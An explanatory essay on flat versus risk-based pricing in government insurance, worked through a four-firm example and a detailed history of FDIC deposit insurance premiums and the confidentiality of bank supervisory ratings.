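# Why Government Insurance Programs Drift Toward Flat or Cross-Subsidized Pricing

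## How a public insurer can set its prices

Governments provide a great deal of insurance, sometimes for free. They promise to repay depositors when a bank fails, pay for repairs to flooded houses, and cover part of the damage from terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents. In *Fiscal Exposures* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, counted 148 federal activities that shift risk or losses onto the government. The government charges nothing for some of these, and where it does charge, it often charges safe and risky customers much the same price. A government that insured extreme losses from AI would also have to decide whether to charge and how much to vary the price with risk, and it would have only a handful of developers to bill.

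The benchmark for any insurance price is the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. A premium equal to the insured party's expected loss is *actuarially fair*. Private insurers have to charge more than that because their premiums also cover running costs and pay shareholders for the risk of unexpectedly large claims, according to a 2022 Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report on federal insurance.

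A *risk-based premium*, or differentiated premium, rises with the expected cost of insuring the party that pays it. A *flat premium* is the same for every insured party, or the same per unit of size, regardless of risk. India's deposit insurer, DICGC, charged a flat premium for more than sixty years. The most recent flat rate was 12 paise a year per 100 rupees of deposits, according to DICGC's *Implementation of Risk Based Premium (RBP) Framework* (2026). A risky bank therefore paid the same premium as a safe bank with the same amount of deposits.

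### Four firms, one price

Suppose a government requires four firms to insure against a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion, and that running the scheme costs nothing. The firms differ only in how likely they are to cause the loss.

| Firm | Yearly chance of loss | Expected cost (actuarially fair premium) | Flat premium | Overpayment under the flat premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | $10 million | $50 million | $40 million |
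| B | 0.2% | $20 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| C | 0.5% | $50 million | $50 million | none |
| D | 1.2% | $120 million | $50 million | −$70 million |

Both methods raise $200 million a year. Under the flat premium, A and B together pay $70 million more than they cost and D pays $70 million less, a transfer called a *cross-subsidy*. C has average costs, so its premiums cover them exactly.

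The example also shows why a government might be the insurer. The four chances add up to 2%, so a claim comes about once in fifty years on average, but it could come in the first year, when the fund holds $200 million and owes $10 billion. A private insurer would need to hold capital for that possibility, while a government can borrow and tax. A government promise to pay losses above what private firms or insurers can bear is a *public backstop*. It often takes the form of *reinsurance*, which is insurance that insurers buy or receive. In US terrorism insurance, as CBO describes it, private companies sell the policies and bear losses up to a deductible, plus a share of losses above it, and the federal government initially covers the rest.

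### Why competition breaks a flat price and compulsion can hold it

In a competitive market, the $50 million price would not last for the same firms. A rival that can tell them apart offers A cover for $15 million and B cover for $25 million, and expects a profit on both. The original insurer is left with C and D, which cost $170 million between them, so it must charge each $85 million. C then finds cover elsewhere for slightly more than $50 million, leaving D to pay its own full cost.

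Van de Ven, Hamstra and colleagues (2022), in *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets*, call this tendency the equivalence principle. Competition eliminates predictable profits on low-risk customers, which were the only money that could pay for predictable losses on high-risk ones. It is only a tendency because insurers stop refining their prices when better information costs too much or when very high premiums would hurt their reputation.

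Firms can also leave the pool when no insurer can tell them apart, provided each firm knows its own risk. If each will pay up to 25% more than its expected loss to avoid the uncertainty, A's limit is $12.5 million and B's is $25 million, so both go without insurance at a price of $50 million. The price for C and D then rises to $85 million. That is above C's limit of $62.5 million, so C leaves too, and only D is still insured, at $120 million.

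This is *adverse selection*, in which cover at an average price attracts the parties most likely to claim and drives away the rest. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, show that such a market can unravel completely even when every customer values cover at more than it costs to provide, as A, B and C do here.

Siegelman (2024), in *Risky Business*, a review essay on the economics of selection, describes the best-known model of how insurers can limit the harm from adverse selection, which Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1976. In the model, the market cannot be stable if two risk groups pay the same price. Insurers instead offer a cheap policy with a large deductible. High-risk customers avoid it because they expect to pay the deductible often, while low-risk customers accept it even though it covers them only partly. However, Siegelman reports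 that researchers have found adverse selection in many insurance markets but by no means all, and that in some the safest customers are the most eager to buy.

If the law makes all four firms buy cover from a single public insurer, A and B may resent paying $50 million, but they cannot leave, and the flat premium still brings in the full $200 million. Einav and Finkelstein describe compulsory purchase as the standard remedy for adverse selection, but add that it can waste money when insurance has administrative costs. If administering a policy cost $4 million a year, covering A would cost $14 million but be worth only $12.5 million to A, so forcing it to buy would be wasteful.

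Compulsory participation, more than public ownership, is what lets an insurer charge people with different risks the same price. Leonard and Zeckhauser (1983) point out in *Public Insurance Provision and Non-Market Failures* that voluntary government schemes, such as US crop insurance, suffer adverse selection just as private ones do. Banning price differences is not enough either if several insurers still compete. Van de Ven and colleagues describe how health insurers under such a ban still try to attract healthy people, for example by advertising or by skimping on the services that sick people want. CBO found that private companies in US crop insurance keep most of the low-risk policies and pass most of the risk of loss on high-risk ones to the government, which raises the program's cost.

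The one other way to hold a flat price is to let taxpayers make up the difference. To keep A in a voluntary pool, the premium could not exceed $12.5 million. Four such premiums raise $50 million, so the treasury would have to cover the other $150 million in an average year. GAO's *Catalogue of Federal Insurance Activities* (2005) treats a decision to charge less than a full premium as a choice to spread the risk across the whole population through taxes. The cross-subsidy then runs from the public to the insured, as well as from one insured party to another.

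### What the flat price does to the riskiest firm

A government can determine who buys insurance by making it compulsory, but this does not make people careful once they are covered. People tend to take less care when someone else bears the loss, a problem known as *moral hazard*. Premiums that rise and fall with risk are one of the main tools for limiting it.

Suppose Firm D can halve its risk, from 1.2% to 0.6% a year, by spending $20 million a year on safety. The spending is worthwhile because it cuts expected losses by $60 million a year, from $120 million to $60 million.

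Under risk-based pricing, D spends $20 million and its premium drops by $60 million, leaving it $40 million ahead. Under a flat premium that the insurer recalculates every year, the same spending would cut the pool's total cost from $200 million to $140 million and each firm's premium from $50 million to $35 million. D would spend $20 million to save $15 million, so it does nothing. The other three firms would have gained $45 million between them without spending anything. If the law fixes the flat rate and nobody recalculates it, D would save nothing.

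A firm in a pool of *n* equal payers keeps only 1/*n* of any reduction it makes in expected losses. In a pool of four, it keeps a quarter, which would still justify cheap precautions. In a pool of a thousand, D's $60 million improvement would cut its own premium by $60,000.

The example leaves out some reasons for a firm to take care that apply whatever the insurer charges. A firm usually bears part of the damage itself, through a deductible or a ruined reputation. A regulator could also order D to spend the $20 million, and governments that insure a risk generally do regulate it. Leonard and Zeckhauser doubt that regulation is an adequate substitute. They argue that it tends toward uniform standards, and that a minimum level of safety then becomes a maximum because nobody earns anything by exceeding it. In their example, a number of companies with well-funded pension plans cut their funding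 toward the required minimum once the US government guaranteed company pensions.

### Flat prices under other names

An insurer can flatten its prices without announcing one uniform rate. Four methods recur in government programs, and the four firms show how much each method flattens prices.

- A *rate cap* is a legal limit on a premium or on how much it may rise in a year. For US flood insurance on a primary, single-family home, CBO gives the legal limits on yearly increases as between 5% and 18%. If D started at $50 million and its premium rose by 18% a year, it would reach its $120 million cost with the sixth increase. At 5% a year it would take eighteen.
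- Broad risk classes put unlike parties in one group at one price. With A and B in a low class and C and D in a high one, the premiums become $15 million and $85 million. C, which paid its exact cost under the flat premium, now overpays by $35 million to support D. Even so, this blunt scheme is enough to change D's behavior. Halving its risk would cut the high-class premium to $55 million, and the $30 million saving exceeds the $20 million expense.
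- A zero premium is a flat premium set at nothing. The US government charges none for its terrorism reinsurance, and Leonard and Zeckhauser made the same complaint in 1983 about federal protection for nuclear plant operators. They objected both that it encouraged nuclear power and that it removed any market signal of how large the risk was.
- Charges after the event come in two forms. A *retrospective premium* is a charge that the insured promise in advance and pay only once a loss has occurred, and *recoupment* is the recovery of government payouts through a later surcharge. If the four firms agreed to split a $10 billion loss equally, each would owe $2.5 billion with a 2% yearly chance, which is worth $50 million a year. In expectation, that is the flat premium again.

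A charge collected after a loss can vary with risk. If the firm that caused the loss paid the whole bill, the charge would follow risk exactly, provided that the firm could still pay. In terrorism insurance, though, the law spreads the bill across all commercial policyholders. CBO notes that the government has not yet had to levy this charge.

### Four explanations, and a claim to test

A government might choose any of these over a risk-based price for four reasons. The first is political pressure. Parties that would pay more under risk-based pricing lobby against it, and according to theories of lobbying, their success depends partly on how many of them there are. The second is fairness, since many people think it wrong to charge someone more for a danger that person did not choose. The third is secrecy, because a visibly high premium would identify a weak firm and might hasten its failure.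 The fourth is ignorance of the risk. When losses are very rare, nobody can say with confidence which party is riskier, or by how much.

According to CBO, federal programs rely less on risk-based prices than private insurers do because the government wants coverage to be affordable and may lack the data to price by risk. The desire for affordability could come from either political pressure or a sense of fairness, and telling those apart requires looking more closely at who fought for which price.

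The idea that public programs drift toward flat or cross-subsidized prices owes much to Leonard and Zeckhauser, who made two claims. The first is that government involvement "militates against pricing at all, much less pricing by risk level." The second is that public insurance starts as a way of sharing a common risk and becomes steadily more redistributive under political pressure. Only the second is about drift, because a program that has always charged a flat rate has not drifted. They supported the second claim with examples, but in several of them (farm support, old-age pensions and medical care), redistribution was arguably part of the purpose from the start.

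Some programs have moved away from flat or cross-subsidized pricing. In *Deposit Insurance in 2026* (2026), the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI) reported that the share of deposit insurers charging differentiated premiums rose from 43% in 2013 to 62% in 2024, and attributed the rise to concern about moral hazard. US flood insurance has begun to rate each building individually instead of relying mainly on broad flood zones. CBO expected premiums to fall for about a quarter of flood policies, partly because those policyholders had been subsidizing the others.

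Such reforms can leave most of a cross-subsidy in place. India replaced its flat deposit insurance premium in April 2026, but Rediff's *RBI to roll out risk-based premium model for deposit insurance* (2026) puts the new range at 8 to 12 paise per 100 rupees, so the riskiest bank pays at most one and a half times what the safest pays. If the four firms faced a range that narrow, A might pay $40 million, B and C $50 million each, and D $60 million. D would still pay half its expected cost, and $60 million of the original $70 million cross-subsidy would remain. Indian banks may well differ less in risk than these four firms do, in which case the narrow range would leave a smaller cross-subsidy.

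## Deposit insurance: from one rate for every bank to prices based on risk

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has insured deposits at US banks since 1934. It charged every bank the same rate until 1993 and has priced by risk since, although nearly all banks paid nothing for ten of those years. Banks finance the insurance fund through premiums that US law calls assessments, so when the FDIC undercharges one group of banks, it generally has to overcharge another.

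### The campaign for a uniform premium

In the early twentieth century, many US states barred banks from opening branches. By 1920 the country had more than 30,000 banks, or one for every 3,444 people, and most were small *unit banks* with a single office. A unit bank in a farming county lent mainly to local farmers, so a fall in crop or land prices could ruin it. A few states had set up deposit insurance before the Civil War. Eight did so between 1907 and 1917, and all eight schemes collapsed in the 1920s.

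Calomiris and White (1994), in *The Origins of Federal Deposit Insurance*, count 150 bills introduced in Congress between 1886 and 1933 to create national deposit insurance. The bills differed over which banks could join and whether the banks or the government would guarantee the deposits. But under all of them, every bank would have paid the same premium for the same protection, so stable banks would have subsidized fragile ones. Unit banks in risky rural states had the most to gain.

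If special interests were behind the bills, support should have come from the states with the weakest banks. There were too few votes to test this, because 147 of the 150 bills never left committee and only one reached a roll call, so Calomiris and White looked at who introduced the bills. They reasoned that members who kept proposing bills with no chance of passing were probably showing voters at home that they had tried.

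The results for the 1920s fit the special-interest account well. In the median state whose members introduced a bill, about 4.7% of state-chartered banks failed each year, compared with 1.1% in the median state whose members did not. The states behind the bills also had fewer bank branches and more farmers. Members from New York, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania had introduced 11 of the first 25 bills but dropped the cause in the early 1900s, as branch banking spread in those states and made their banks more stable.

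The evidence from other periods is weaker. Calomiris and White found no clear difference between the two groups of states in the nineteenth century. In the 1913 roll call, the median supportive state had a higher failure rate among state-chartered banks than the median opposing state, but the average rate was lower in supportive states (0.13% against 0.19%). The 1913 bill also covered only members of the new Federal Reserve System, so small banks that didn't plan to join had a reason to oppose it.

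The 1933 victory is harder to explain with this theory. Thousands of unit banks had failed by then, which should have reduced their influence as an interest group. President Roosevelt and the American Bankers Association (ABA) both opposed deposit insurance, yet it passed almost unanimously. Calomiris and White argue that the bank failures of the early 1930s, which cost savers money nationwide, had turned an obscure dispute among bankers into a public issue. Henry Steagall, the Alabama congressman who chaired the House banking committee, used that attention to win support. By 1933 politicians were courting small depositors, even though they had no organized lobby.

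Both sides appealed to fairness. Bankers called it unjust to make well-managed banks subsidize badly run ones, and large city banks complained that the premiums ignored risk. Supporters replied that depositors should not lose their savings because of bankers' mistakes. That is a reason to insure deposits, but not a reason to charge every bank the same rate.

### Sixty years at one rate

The Banking Act of 1935 set the permanent premium at one-twelfth of 1% of deposits, or about 8.3 *basis points* (hundredths of 1%). A bank paid this on all its domestic deposits, but the insurance covered only the first $5,000 per depositor. The bank paid about $42 a year for a customer with $50,000, ten times the charge for a customer with $5,000, though both had the same $5,000 of cover. Large city banks, which had more wealthy customers, therefore subsidized small rural banks even apart from any difference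 in risk.

The flat rate lasted, but banks soon stopped paying the full amount. By 1950 the fund held more than $1 billion, and bankers were complaining that both the fund and their premiums were too large. Under a law passed that year, the FDIC began to return part of the premiums annually. Calomiris and White describe the law as a compromise within the industry, in which large banks got the rebates and small banks got a higher insurance limit.

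The bank failures of the 1980s drained the fund and ended the rebates. In 1989 Congress raised the flat rate, set a minimum fund size of 1.25% of insured deposits, and told the FDIC to study risk-based premiums. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) recounts that people had debated the idea throughout the 1980s, but the FDIC had no legal power to adopt it. The FDIC's 1990 study recommended charging by risk, both to reduce the cross-subsidy and to give banks a reason to be careful. Congress required risk-based premiums in 1991.

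### Nine prices, close together

The first risk-based schedule, which took effect in 1993, sorted banks by capital and supervisory rating. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer lose anything. The supervisory rating, now called CAMELS, runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and regulators keep it confidential. The schedule divided each measure into three levels, making nine groups. The table shows what each group paid from 1993 to 1995, in basis points of domestic deposits, and the share of such banks that failed within five years, based on data from 1985 to 2000.

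| Capital | Rating 1 or 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23 (0.77% failed) | 26 (2.67%) | 29 (6.78%) |
| Adequately capitalized | 26 (2.03%) | 29 (5.51%) | 30 (14.43%) |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 29 (2.30%) | 30 (7.10%) | 31 (28.84%) |

Banks in the riskiest group failed about 37 times as often as banks in the safest group, but their premium rate was only about a third higher. Some groups paid the same rate despite very different risks. For example, three groups with failure rates ranging from 2.30% to 6.78% all paid 29 basis points.

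By a rough calculation, these rates were far from actuarially fair. If each failure costs the FDIC 10% of the bank's deposits, and the five-year failure rates are spread evenly over the five years, the expected cost is about 1.5 basis points a year for the safest group and 58 for the riskiest. On those assumptions, the riskiest banks paid a little over half their expected cost and the safest paid about fifteen times theirs.

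Banks therefore had only a weak incentive to reduce their risk. A bank with $1 billion in deposits that moved from the riskiest group to the safest would have reduced the FDIC's expected losses by about $5.6 million a year, but its premium would have dropped by only $800,000.

Garnett and colleagues give two reasons for the narrow range. The first is that the fund needed rebuilding. Until it reached its target, the law required premiums to average at least about 23 basis points. Most banks were in the safest group, so that group had to pay far more than its own expected cost. Much of the overpayment therefore covered past failures rather than subsidizing banks that were weak in 1993.

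The second reason is that high premiums could have pushed weak banks into failure, leaving the FDIC to pay their depositors. The agency admitted that undercharging the weakest banks meant overcharging the safer ones, but considered the narrow range a reasonable first step.

This second reason does not quite match any of the four explanations for flat pricing. It resembles the secrecy argument, since both concern hastening a weak bank's failure, but here the bill itself would do the damage even if nobody else saw it. Ignorance does not explain the narrow range well either. The FDIC knew enough to rank the groups, and it knew that the gaps between its rates were probably smaller than the gaps in expected losses.

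The FDIC also considered adding a tenth group, with a lower rate, for banks that posed minimal risk. It received 108 comment letters, most of them in favor, but the commenters could not agree on which banks should qualify. The discount would have meant higher rates for all other banks, including weak ones, and the agency dropped the idea.

### A decade in which most banks paid nothing

By mid-1995, the main bank insurance fund had reached its target of 1.25% of insured deposits. The FDIC soon cut premiums so far that 92% of banks paid only the legal minimum of $2,000 a year (Feldman 1998, *A brief history of reserves and premiums*). A 1996 law then abolished the minimum and barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks anything while the fund was at or above its target. From 1997 through 2006, about 95% of banks paid nothing.

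The remaining banks paid between 3 and 27 basis points. The schedule set the same rate for the great majority of banks, even though it had nominally become more sensitive to risk, with the gap between the best and worst rates growing from 8 basis points to 27.

The law treated premiums as contributions to a fund, and the fund was full. Insuring deposits for another year still had a cost, but banks that had not helped to fill the fund were insured for free. In 2005 the FDIC's chairman, Donald Powell, told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks held $262 billion in deposits and had never paid a premium. He said older, slower-growing banks were in effect subsidizing them. Garnett and colleagues add that new banks fail more often than established ones.

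This is one of the clearer cases of the drift that Leonard and Zeckhauser predicted. The program began to charge by risk, but within four years it had stopped doing so for most banks. The drift was later reversed when a law passed in February 2006 gave the FDIC the power to charge every bank, which it had requested from Congress in 2001. The same law gave established banks about $4.7 billion in credits for their past payments.

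Those credits also offset so many of the new premiums that the fund barely grew relative to insured deposits in 2007, rising from 1.21% to 1.22%, according to *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter in the FDIC's history of the 2008 crisis. Between 2008 and 2013, 489 banks and thrifts failed.

### Sharper prices after 2006

The 2007 schedule replaced the nine groups with four. Banks in the safest group, which included most banks, paid 5 to 7 basis points depending on their finances and the details of their ratings, and the other three groups paid 10, 28 and 43. New banks in the safest group paid 7. The FDIC again kept rates for the weakest banks well below what past failures suggested they would cost, because it feared that higher rates would cause some of them to fail.

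During the crisis, this schedule distinguished the riskiest banks from the safest, but it was less accurate near the top. Of the banks in the riskiest group between 2007 and 2012, about 61% failed within five years, compared with 0.5% of the safest quarter of the top group. Banks in the riskiest quarter of the top group failed almost as often as those in the second group (4.57% against 4.82%), although in 2007 and 2008 they had paid at most 7 basis points and the second group had paid 10. In 2009 the FDIC widened the spread within the top group from 2 basis points to 4. It also began to adjust premiums for how banks borrow, because some kinds of debt increase the insurer's loss when a bank fails.

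The crisis also showed that deposit insurance premiums partly cover losses that have already occurred. Losses pushed the fund's balance below zero in 2009, and the FDIC raised rates for all banks by 7 basis points and collected a one-time charge of $5.5 billion. It then made banks pay their regular premiums about three years in advance, which brought in $45.7 billion. Surviving banks thus paid for the losses of failed banks, which no premium schedule could charge after they had failed.

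The FDIC later rewrote its formulas with data from these failures, for large banks in 2011 and for small ones in 2016. Garnett and colleagues report how well the old and new small-bank formulas ranked banks by risk, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With data from 2006, the old formula scored 0.35 and the new one 0.70. The comparison is biased toward the new formula because the FDIC had built it from the same failures it was tested on. The FDIC had designed the old formula to predict downgrades in supervisory ratings because very few banks had failed in the preceding years.

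### Large banks take on more of the bill

A bank's premium is its rate multiplied by an assessment base, so changing the base can shift premiums among banks as much as changing the rates. Until 2011 the base was domestic deposits, which favored large banks because they borrow more from other sources. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the 2008 crisis, changed the base to total assets minus tangible equity, which is roughly everything a bank owes.

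The FDIC adjusted its rates so that the industry's total premiums stayed about the same. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets had held about 20% of the industry's assets and paid about 30% of the premiums. After the change they paid about 20%, and large banks paid the difference.

Congress intended this result, and Garnett and colleagues note that its members also considered the new base a better measure of risk. They had a point, because under the old base a bank could lower its premium by replacing deposits with secured borrowing, which can make its failure more expensive for the FDIC.

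Another part of the same law was harder to defend as risk pricing. Congress raised the insurance fund's minimum size from 1.15% to 1.35% of insured deposits and told the FDIC to shield small banks from the cost. Large banks had to pay a surcharge toward the increase, no matter how safe they were.

After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC protected all their depositors, including those above the insurance limit. It recovered the cost through a special assessment on other banks' uninsured deposits, which it planned to collect over eight quarters from the start of 2024, initially at 3.36 basis points a quarter. The rate was the same for every bank that had to pay, so a sound bank with many large depositors could owe more than a weak bank with few. The vast majority of community banks were exempt, according to ICBA, the trade association for small US banks.

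### The current schedule

Small banks insured for at least five years now pay between 5 and 32 basis points before adjustments, according to Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The rate depends on financial data and supervisory ratings. The highest rate is 6.4 times the lowest, compared with about 1.3 times in 1993.

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to cut these rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones, and to raise the dividing line between them from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets. Large banks could earn a further cut of up to 1 basis point by preparing to share information that would help the FDIC sell them if they failed. The agency estimated that the industry would pay $4 billion less a year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026).

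The proposal follows an old pattern of cutting premiums once the fund looks healthy. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, put the fund at 1.43% of insured deposits, according to Traders Union's *FDIC outlines bank resolution overhaul and assessment cuts*. That is above the legal minimum of 1.35% but well below the long-term target of 2%, which the FDIC reaffirmed in *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026*. The agency chose that target after calculating that, with moderate, steady premiums, the fund would have needed more than 2% before each of the last two banking crises to stay above zero.

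Unlike the 1996 law, the proposal would still charge every bank. Rates for small banks would range from 3 to 30 basis points, leaving the gap between the lowest and highest unchanged.

Both main trade associations welcomed the cuts. ICBA argued that lower rates would keep community banks from bearing the cost of risks posed by banks that are too big to fail. Much of the public argument since 2010 has likewise been between small and large banks. Safe and risky banks have not divided in the same way, perhaps because a bank's size is public and lasting while its rating is secret and can change.

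### Is a fair premium possible, or desirable?

A bank knows more about its own loans than its insurer does. In *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (1992), the economists Yuk-Shee Chan, Stuart Greenbaum and Anjan Thakor argued that this makes fair risk-based premiums impossible in a competitive, deregulated banking industry, except in special cases.

Suppose that a safe bank costs $1 million a year to insure and a risky one costs $5 million, and that only the banks know which is which. If the insurer charges each bank a fair premium based on what it reports, the risky bank can save $4 million by claiming to be safe. The insurer might require something in return for the low premium, such as more capital, hoping that only safe banks would accept. But this works only if meeting the requirement would cost the risky bank more than the $4 million it saves, or if reporting honestly earns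 the bank a profit it would be afraid to lose. Under strong competition, banks earn no such profit. The insurer would have to create one through a subsidy, and the premium would then no longer be fair.

Xavier Freixas and Jean-Charles Rochet replied in a 1998 paper, *Fair Pricing of Deposit Insurance. Is It Possible? Yes. Is It Desirable? No.* In their more general model, an insurer can set fair premiums that banks have no reason to evade, but some cross-subsidy usually leaves society better off. The logic is similar to that of the large deductible in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model. Terms strict enough to stop risky banks from posing as safe ones also restrict banks that really are safe. Slightly undercharging risky banks gives them less reason to pretend, so the insurer can relax those terms.

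This matters less in practice the more the insurer can find out for itself. The FDIC does not have to take a bank's word, because examiners inspect the loans. In 1993, some commenters wanted the agency to use only objective measures, but it put a lot of weight on supervisory ratings because it judged that examiners learned more than published accounts revealed. Inspection reduces the bank's information advantage but does not eliminate it, so the case for some cross-subsidy is weaker but still holds.

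Banks that receive a lasting subsidy may grow, a drawback that a single-period model can miss. Powell made this complaint about the zero-premium years, when new and fast-growing banks added insured deposits at no charge.

### Whether premiums changed what banks did

High failure rates in the groups charged higher premiums show that the FDIC could identify risky banks, but not that the higher premiums made any bank safer. There is much less evidence on that question.

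The most direct evidence comes from the 2011 change in the assessment base. Garnett and colleagues describe a 2013 study for the Bank for International Settlements by Lawrence Kreicher, Robert McCauley and Patrick McGuire. It found that once premiums applied to wholesale borrowing, US-chartered banks, especially large ones, relied less on it and more on domestic deposits, which are more stable. US branches of foreign banks, which the change did not affect, did not make this shift.

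That comparison makes it more likely that the premium caused the change, although other parts of Dodd-Frank were taking effect in the same period. But the comparison concerns how banks borrow, and a bank can change its funding without making safer loans.

The state insurance schemes of the 1920s offer older evidence of what happens without risk-based prices. Calomiris and White describe insured banking systems that grew unusually fast during the farm boom of the First World War, mostly through small banks with little capital. When farm prices collapsed, these banks failed at high rates and had the least left to repay depositors. Falling land prices also hurt uninsured banks in farming states, but insured banks did worse. This is good evidence of moral hazard under uniform premiums, though it cannot show how much of the damage risk-based premiums would have prevented.

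### Adoption outside the United States

Many other countries have since followed the United States, and by IADI's count 62% of deposit insurers had differentiated premiums in 2024. A 2014 European Union directive requires banks' contributions to national deposit guarantee schemes to reflect both the amount of deposits covered and the risk each bank poses. Some of the worldwide increase since 2013 therefore probably comes from this directive rather than from separate national decisions.

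Such a count also includes any system whose premiums differ between banks, however slightly. India now qualifies with its narrow range of premiums, as does the United States, and the FDIC's 1993 schedule would qualify too.

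## Why bank ratings, and the premiums based on them, are kept secret

A US bank's deposit insurance premium depends partly on a rating from its regulators that the bank is not allowed to disclose. Regulators fear that if a bad rating were published, depositors would withdraw their money and a bank that might have recovered would fail. An insurer with that fear could charge every bank the same premium, so that premiums would not reveal which banks are weak. The FDIC instead charges different premiums and keeps each bank's premium confidential.

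### From the examination to the premium

US regulators grade more than 8,500 banks, savings associations and credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). Examiners rate each institution from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, known together as CAMELS. They then assign an overall, or composite, rating on the same scale, and can give some of these components more weight than others. Under definitions that regulators proposed in the Federal Register (2026), failure "appears unlikely" for a bank rated 3, is "a distinct possibility" at 4 and is "highly probable" at 5.

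Some evidence supports the FDIC's trust in its examiners. The same Federal Register notice cites 2025 research by Correia and colleagues, who found that the ratings were more informative about bank failure than balance sheets alone.

The FDIC sets a small, established bank's premium partly from a weighted average of the bank's six component ratings, in which capital and management count for a quarter each. It also uses financial ratios from the bank's accounts.

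The premium has to be secret too, because anyone who knew it could infer the rating. Outsiders could estimate a bank's capital from its published accounts, so if a well-capitalized bank had disclosed that it paid 29 basis points under the 1993 schedule, it would also have revealed that examiners rated it 4 or 5. FDIC rules therefore extend the disclosure ban to any part of a bank's risk assignment that reflects the examiners' judgment.

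### The insurers who asked for the ratings

By early 2005, regulators had learned that some private insurers were asking banks for their CAMELS ratings, and that some required them. These insurers sold directors' and officers' liability cover, which protects a company's leaders against lawsuits over how they ran it. The insurers wanted to use the ratings as the FDIC does, to judge how risky each bank was.

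The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies responded with an *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005). They reminded banks that an examination report belongs to the agency that wrote it. A bank may share the report with its directors, lawyers and auditors, but showing it to an insurer without the agency's permission is illegal and can bring criminal penalties. The agencies said banks should refer insurers to public information instead, such as quarterly accounts, private credit ratings and published enforcement orders. They also asked the national association of state insurance regulators to help stop insurers' requests.

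The government knew more about banks' risk than private insurers did, and the law preserved that advantage by keeping bank ratings secret. The common explanation for flat public premiums, that governments know too little about the risk, therefore does not apply here.

### How a published grade could come true

To illustrate the regulators' argument, suppose a bank has $40 million in cash and $960 million in loans. It owes depositors $920 million, leaving $80 million of capital. Examiners rate it 4 but expect it to recover, and then the rating becomes public.

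Insured depositors have little reason to leave. But about 40% of US deposits were uninsured in mid-2019, according to *Information Management in Times of Crisis* (Anderson and Copeland, 2020). At this bank, that share would be $368 million. If those depositors withdraw everything, the bank uses up its cash and must raise another $328 million by selling loans. Buyers who know the bank has to sell pay 80 cents on the dollar, so it must sell $410 million of loans and loses $82 million. That loss exceeds its capital, so the bank is now insolvent even though every borrower was still paying.

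A depositor who thinks the examiners were wrong should still withdraw if other depositors seem likely to, because the last to withdraw may not get all their money back. A published rating can therefore cause a run even if it is wrong. This argument is much weaker for a bank whose deposits are nearly all insured.

### The argument after the 2023 failures

After Silicon Valley Bank and two other large regional banks failed in the first half of 2023, some critics called for regulators to publish the ratings. William Isaac, who chaired the FDIC in the early 1980s, opposed this in *Why regulators’ confidential bank ratings should not be public information*, published in The Hill. He blamed the failures on the banks' managers and directors, and on supervisors who had the powers they needed but did not act promptly.

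Isaac agreed with the critics that publication would subject weak banks to strong market discipline, but he objected that this discipline would act too fast. He said that roughly half of the banks rated 5 eventually recover, and that publication would leave them far less time to do so. He also warned that panic could spread to other banks, but did not estimate how likely this was.

His other objection was that publication would change the ratings. Examiners who knew that a bad rating could ruin a bank would be under enormous pressure to give a better one, especially to a large bank. Inflated ratings would also make premiums less accurate. Isaac preferred to publish the facts behind a rating, including any enforcement action, but not the rating.

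Those who favor disclosure argue that uninsured depositors and investors can't discipline a bank if they don't know its condition. Secrecy also protects supervisors from scrutiny. The public learned how examiners had rated Silicon Valley Bank only after it failed, when the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision. Confidentiality also didn't prevent the run, which began after the bank itself announced losses on its bonds and a plan to raise capital.

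Outsiders can guess many ratings. American Banker's *Bank Exam Ratings May Not Be as Secret as You Think* describes private firms that imitate CAMELS ratings using banks' public accounts. One of them, Institutional Risk Analytics, also estimated banks' deposit insurance premiums, and its senior vice president said he had been told the estimates were "very close." Bert Ely, a banking consultant, thought an outsider could get within one notch of a bank's actual rating.

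If so, publication might reveal less than regulators fear. But an official rating matters more than a private estimate because the agencies that assign it also influence whether the bank stays open. Jerome Fons of Kroll Bond Ratings told American Banker that regulators are highly likely to close a bank they have rated 5, so their rating matters even if another model is better.

### When the names came out in 1932

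No one has tested what happens when CAMELS ratings are published, but the US government unintentionally ran a similar test in 1932. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency, had been lending to struggling banks in secret since February, and had even sent its messages in code. On August 22, the clerk of the House of Representatives began publishing partial lists of the borrowers (Anbil and Vossmeyer 2017, *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*).

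Because the lists were partial, Sriya Anbil, an economist at the Federal Reserve, could compare listed banks with unlisted ones. In *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), she found that depositors withdrew more from the listed banks. *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (Vossmeyer, 2016) reports that an earlier version of her study estimated that being listed lowered a bank's ratio of deposits to assets by 5% to 7%. As later lists added more banks, the effect faded for those named first.

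To test whether banks became reluctant to ask for help, Vossmeyer counted daily requests to the RFC from banks in Alabama, Arkansas, Michigan, Mississippi and Tennessee. Before publication, an average of 3.45 banks a day applied for the first time. Afterward, until federal deposit insurance began in 1934, the average was 0.60. Total requests fell much less, from 4.71 a day to 4.03, because existing borrowers kept coming back.

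Some of the drop in new applicants may have occurred because the neediest banks had already applied. Fear of rejection is an unlikely explanation, since the RFC did not begin rejecting more applications. Vossmeyer also found a clear shift at the date of the first newspaper list, using a statistical model that accounted for the number of applications on the previous day.

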